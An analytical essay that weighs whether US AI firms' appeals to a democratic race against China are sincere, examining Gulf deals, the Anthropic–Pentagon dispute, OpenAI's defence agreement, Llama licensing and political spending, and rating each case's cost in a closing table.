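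Google is a clearer test because it rents out computing power. A Chinese developer that can't import advanced chips can rent time on them in another country, so someone mainly worried about a Chinese lead should accept strict rules for cloud companies. In its March 2025 filing, Google instead complained about the burden on American providers and asked for what its cloud business needed, without giving anything up. Google could defend looser rules for some countries by arguing that customers there might otherwise turn to Alibaba or Huawei and depend on China, but that doesn't explain why rules on Chinese customers in particular should be loose.

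### Money and data centres in the Gulf

If American AI companies saw AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy, they would be wary of the Gulf monarchies. If their concern were only that China must not lead, they would have reason to do business with them, since a Gulf state that builds on American technology is a customer China has lost. All the companies that do business there can appeal to the concern about China, but some have also used the language of democracy against autocracy.

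Of these companies, OpenAI has the partner that conflicts most with what it says about democracy. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build on "democratic AI". The first project it announced was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Hereditary rulers govern the UAE and ban political parties. OpenAI's main partner there is G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was already backing both OpenAI and Stargate in the United States.

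A reasonable defence of the project is that it extends American influence. G42 had close ties to Huawei, and under American pressure it removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. That is a real gain for anyone who wants American technology to prevail, but it is not a gain for democracy, so the word "democratic" describes only the supplier.

The project could also weaken the lead it is meant to protect. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts in 2027. If that estimate was right, the finished campus could power the training of a frontier model in an autocracy. American operators and security rules would reduce the danger, but the UAE would still control the land and the power supply.

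Anthropic has also taken Gulf money, though with more visible discomfort. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The refusal cost Anthropic nothing, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. A company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund bought a large part of the stake. By July 2025, Amodei had told staff that Anthropic needed Gulf capital. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on September 2, two days before it banned Chinese-owned customers. MGX helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

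Anthropic gives up some cheap power and quick construction if it keeps to Amodei's opposition to large training centres in the region. But it dropped most of the principle when keeping it would have cost the company billions in investment.

Musk's xAI raised money from the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Oman and from the Saudi investment company Kingdom Holding. In November 2025 it announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state. Musk seldom makes the democracy-versus-autocracy claim, so these deals conflict less with his public statements than similar deals do with Altman's. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk tried to obstruct Stargate UAE in May 2025, warning G42 that Trump wouldn't approve the plan unless it included xAI. If accurate, the report suggests that he objected to the deal being with OpenAI, not to the UAE having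 advanced chips.

Google Cloud agreed in 2024 to develop an AI hub in Saudi Arabia with the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. That makes four of the five companies that have taken money from the Gulf or planned data centres there. This commercial opportunity probably explains their conduct better than any differences between their leaders' beliefs.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

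Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries, and he had to apply this within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of an appeals court's opinion, describes the sequence of events. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to agree.

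Amodei refused a day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported intelligence work against foreign targets and partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but current models weren't reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

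On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one and blocked Trump's ban (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument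 that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

### What the refusal cost

In court filings that March, Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). The head of public sector sales said that more than half a billion dollars a year in expected revenue could shrink or disappear. The chief commercial officer said that a partner had switched to a competitor for a Food and Drug Administration project, which eliminated more than $100 million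 in expected revenue, and that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth $180 million with financial institutions. The same officer said that a $15 million contract was on hold and that one customer had halved a $10 million contract.

Those commercial examples total about $300 million. With the public sector revenue, the specific losses come to about $800 million, though some may be counted twice. The rest of the "multiple billions" was a forecast of how other customers would react. Anthropic had to show serious harm to get the court to intervene, so it had reason to emphasize the worst plausible outcome, although lying to the court would have been risky for its executives.

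Anthropic sounded calmer when it addressed customers. A few days before the lawsuit, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) said the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. In October Anthropic told investors only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). These statements can all be true, because customers can be frightened away even if they aren't legally covered, but Anthropic emphasized what suited each audience.

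Anthropic grew rapidly despite the dispute. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), which found investors divided over how much the dispute would hurt. LightSource reports that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on February 28. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* describes revenue passing $30 billion after the designation. This growth shows that the company could afford to refuse, though its revenue might have grown even faster if it hadn't.

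For judging Amodei's motives, what matters is the cost he expected. He listed the threats in his own statement, including the supply chain designation, so he knew about them when he refused. A purely commercial leader would have refused only if

B > C + pL,

where B is the expected benefit in users, staff and reputation, C is the lost contract, p is the chance that the government would carry out its threat, and L is the further business lost if it did. Suppose that C is $0.2 billion and p is 50%. If L is $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, the refusal would have had to bring in more than $1.2 billion. If L is only $300 million, the benefit would have had to exceed $350 million, which an ambitious executive might well have hoped for from grateful employees and customers.

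The first calculation is closer to how the situation would have looked in February. The government was threatening a punishment that no American company had ever received, and nobody could be confident that it would affect only military contracts. Amodei could expect employees to approve, but he could hardly have expected Claude to top the app charts two days later. A commercial explanation is possible, but only if he was very lucky or very good at predicting public opinion. The refusal is the best evidence of sincerity in any of the five companies' public records.

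Amodei's refusal of Hegseth's terms is evidence that he wanted limits on what a democracy does with AI, even if they somewhat reduced its military advantage. A leader who thought beating China mattered more than anything else would have accepted the terms, because the American armed forces would then have had Claude without restrictions. However, his limits on surveillance protect only Americans, not citizens of allied democracies, which fits a concern about abuse by one's own government better than a general defence of democracy.

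### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On February 27, the day Trump banned Anthropic, Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. It lists prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

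The framing predicts such an agreement, since a company that wants democracies to lead should be willing to help their armed forces. The agreement also brought OpenAI revenue and influence just as Anthropic was losing both. However, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk. Taking these positions could have annoyed Hegseth, though OpenAI would also benefit if the government could not blacklist AI companies at will.

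OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether existing law is enough protection. Altman said the Pentagon already reflected his principles in law and policy. Amodei complained that current law permits things it shouldn't, such as buying Americans' data in bulk. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* similarly objects that past governments have stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance. It quotes two OpenAI employees in reply. One said the agreement doesn't permit analyzing bulk data bought from brokers, and the other said the Pentagon has no legal authority to do this. The second claim is hard to believe, because the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had searched purchased location data on Americans without a warrant.

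OpenAI later added more explicit language on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Outsiders still can't check most of the limits, which The Intercept (2026) complained about at the time. The Intercept later obtained records through a lawsuit showing that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The request doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, but it does show the kind of pressure the limits have to withstand.

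OpenAI has since moved further into defence. In November it hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Amodei refused them, according to TechYes. Google also has military contracts, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, uses government records to describe close relationships between the military and all four companies. Google had once accepted a loss in the other direction. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it let a contract for analysing drone footage expire. Its return to military work fits what Hassabis and Manyika wrote about democracies in 2025, but the framing and the revenue now recommend the same thing, so the work tells outsiders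 little about anyone's motives.

### Llama in Chinese and American hands

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot by further training an early version of Llama on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that its licence prohibited military use and that a single outdated model was irrelevant to the competition with China. Three days later, Meta announced an exception to this prohibition for American defence agencies and their contractors.

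Meta gave up nothing by making the exception, which helped it politically when some legislators were attacking open models. Several contractors were already using Llama, so Meta must have been preparing the exception before the Reuters article, which therefore can't fully explain it. Even so, the two events show how weak the licence was as a restriction. The Chinese researchers downloaded the model without Meta's permission, which the American agencies needed because they obey licences.

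Meta did not license its Llama models that could process images, released in September 2024 and April 2025, to people or companies based in the European Union, where it objected to the regulations. Meta acted where it faced legal risk, which in this case meant excluding people in democracies. It included no such exclusion for China. One might have deterred ordinary Chinese companies with foreign business, though Meta could reply that the Chinese military would have ignored it. Excluding China would at least have matched Zuckerberg's argument that America and its allies should benefit most.

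### Musk's business in China

Tesla earned about $21 billion in China in 2024, roughly a fifth of its revenue, and its Shanghai factory makes around half of its cars. None of the other four leaders has as much to lose as Musk from a quarrel with Beijing. Meta earns a good deal from Chinese advertisers, but it has no factories that the Chinese government could close.

Musk has sometimes said what Beijing would like to hear. In July 2023, the month he called himself "pro-China", Tesla joined Chinese carmakers in a pledge to promote "core socialist values". That September he described Taiwan as an integral part of China, and Taiwan's foreign minister replied that Taiwan was "not for sale". Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so someone worried about China winning the AI race had good reason to be careful when talking about Taiwan's status.

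His later warnings about Chinese dominance are weak evidence that he is independent of these interests. He praises China's factories, power plants and workers alongside them and doesn't criticise its government, so the warnings are unlikely to offend anyone in Beijing. They also support his case for robots and data centres in space.

Tesla's decision to stay in China is weak evidence about whether Musk fears a Chinese lead in AI. Leaving would cost the company so much that almost any leader would stay, even one who feared such a lead. Musk's silence about China's political system is a little more informative because criticizing it would cost Tesla less than leaving, though his views on superintelligence could also explain the silence.

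### Political spending

Leading the Future, the political fund to which Brockman gave $25 million, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz. Its leaders invoke China when they explain its purpose. They said a New York AI safety bill by Alex Bores, a state legislator who was running for Congress, would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. But one of the fund's main advertising campaigns against Bores attacked his former employer, Palantir, for its work with immigration authorities. Presumably the fund didn't think fear of China would move voters in Manhattan, and meant that argument for journalists, officials and donors.

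Meta set up its own political funds in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. It presented the funds as a way to keep America a leader in technology and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and said he wanted to help America stay ahead in AI. Musk spent over $250 million in the 2024 election, far more than any of the others, but AI and China weren't central to that campaign.

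In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. The group also wants export controls on chips, partly to preserve America's advantage over authoritarian adversaries. So donors on both sides of the dispute over state laws cite competition between countries.

These sums are large, but spending money to get favourable laws is an investment rather than a sacrifice. Brockman's donation would help OpenAI, and Meta's would help Meta, if they stopped burdensome rules. Anthropic's donation is harder to classify because the group it funded supports rules that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. But the donation could also lead to chip controls that Anthropic wants, and it pleased employees and customers who care about safety.

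### How costly each case was

In the table, "costly" means a company knowingly gave up substantial money or political favour to act on its stated view. "Cheap" means it gave up little or its conduct also served its business. "Unclear" means it is disputed how much the company gave up, or a sincere leader and a commercially motivated one could both have acted the same way.

| Case | Rating | Reason |
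|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers | Costly | It lost several hundred million dollars by its own account, and no frontier competitor had followed by October 2025; the ban also made distillation harder |
| Anthropic's support for chip controls | Unclear | It risked angering Nvidia and the White House, but lost no sales and hindered Chinese competitors |
| Anthropic's Gulf investment | Cheap | It took the money and gave up only the option of training centres in the region |
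| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Costly | Amodei knew about the threats when he refused; later growth softened the loss |
| OpenAI's block on users in China | Cheap | Beijing would probably not have allowed ChatGPT, and Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models there |
| OpenAI's data centres in the UAE | Cheap | The project brings computing power and investment from an undemocratic partner |
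| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Cheap | It gained a contract, though it also spoke up for Anthropic |
| Google's military work | Cheap | The framing and its revenue recommend the same thing |
| Google's position on export rules | Cheap | It asked for what its cloud business needed |
| Meta's release of Llama to American agencies | Cheap | It cost nothing and helped answer criticism of Chinese military use |
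| xAI's Gulf deals | Cheap | They bring money and a data centre, and Musk rarely claims to be defending democracy |
| Tesla's business in China | Unclear | Leaving would cost so much that even a sincere leader would probably stay |
| Political spending by Brockman and Meta | Cheap | It could buy rules that help their companies |
| Anthropic's political donation | Unclear | The group supports rules that would bind Anthropic, but also policies that would help it |
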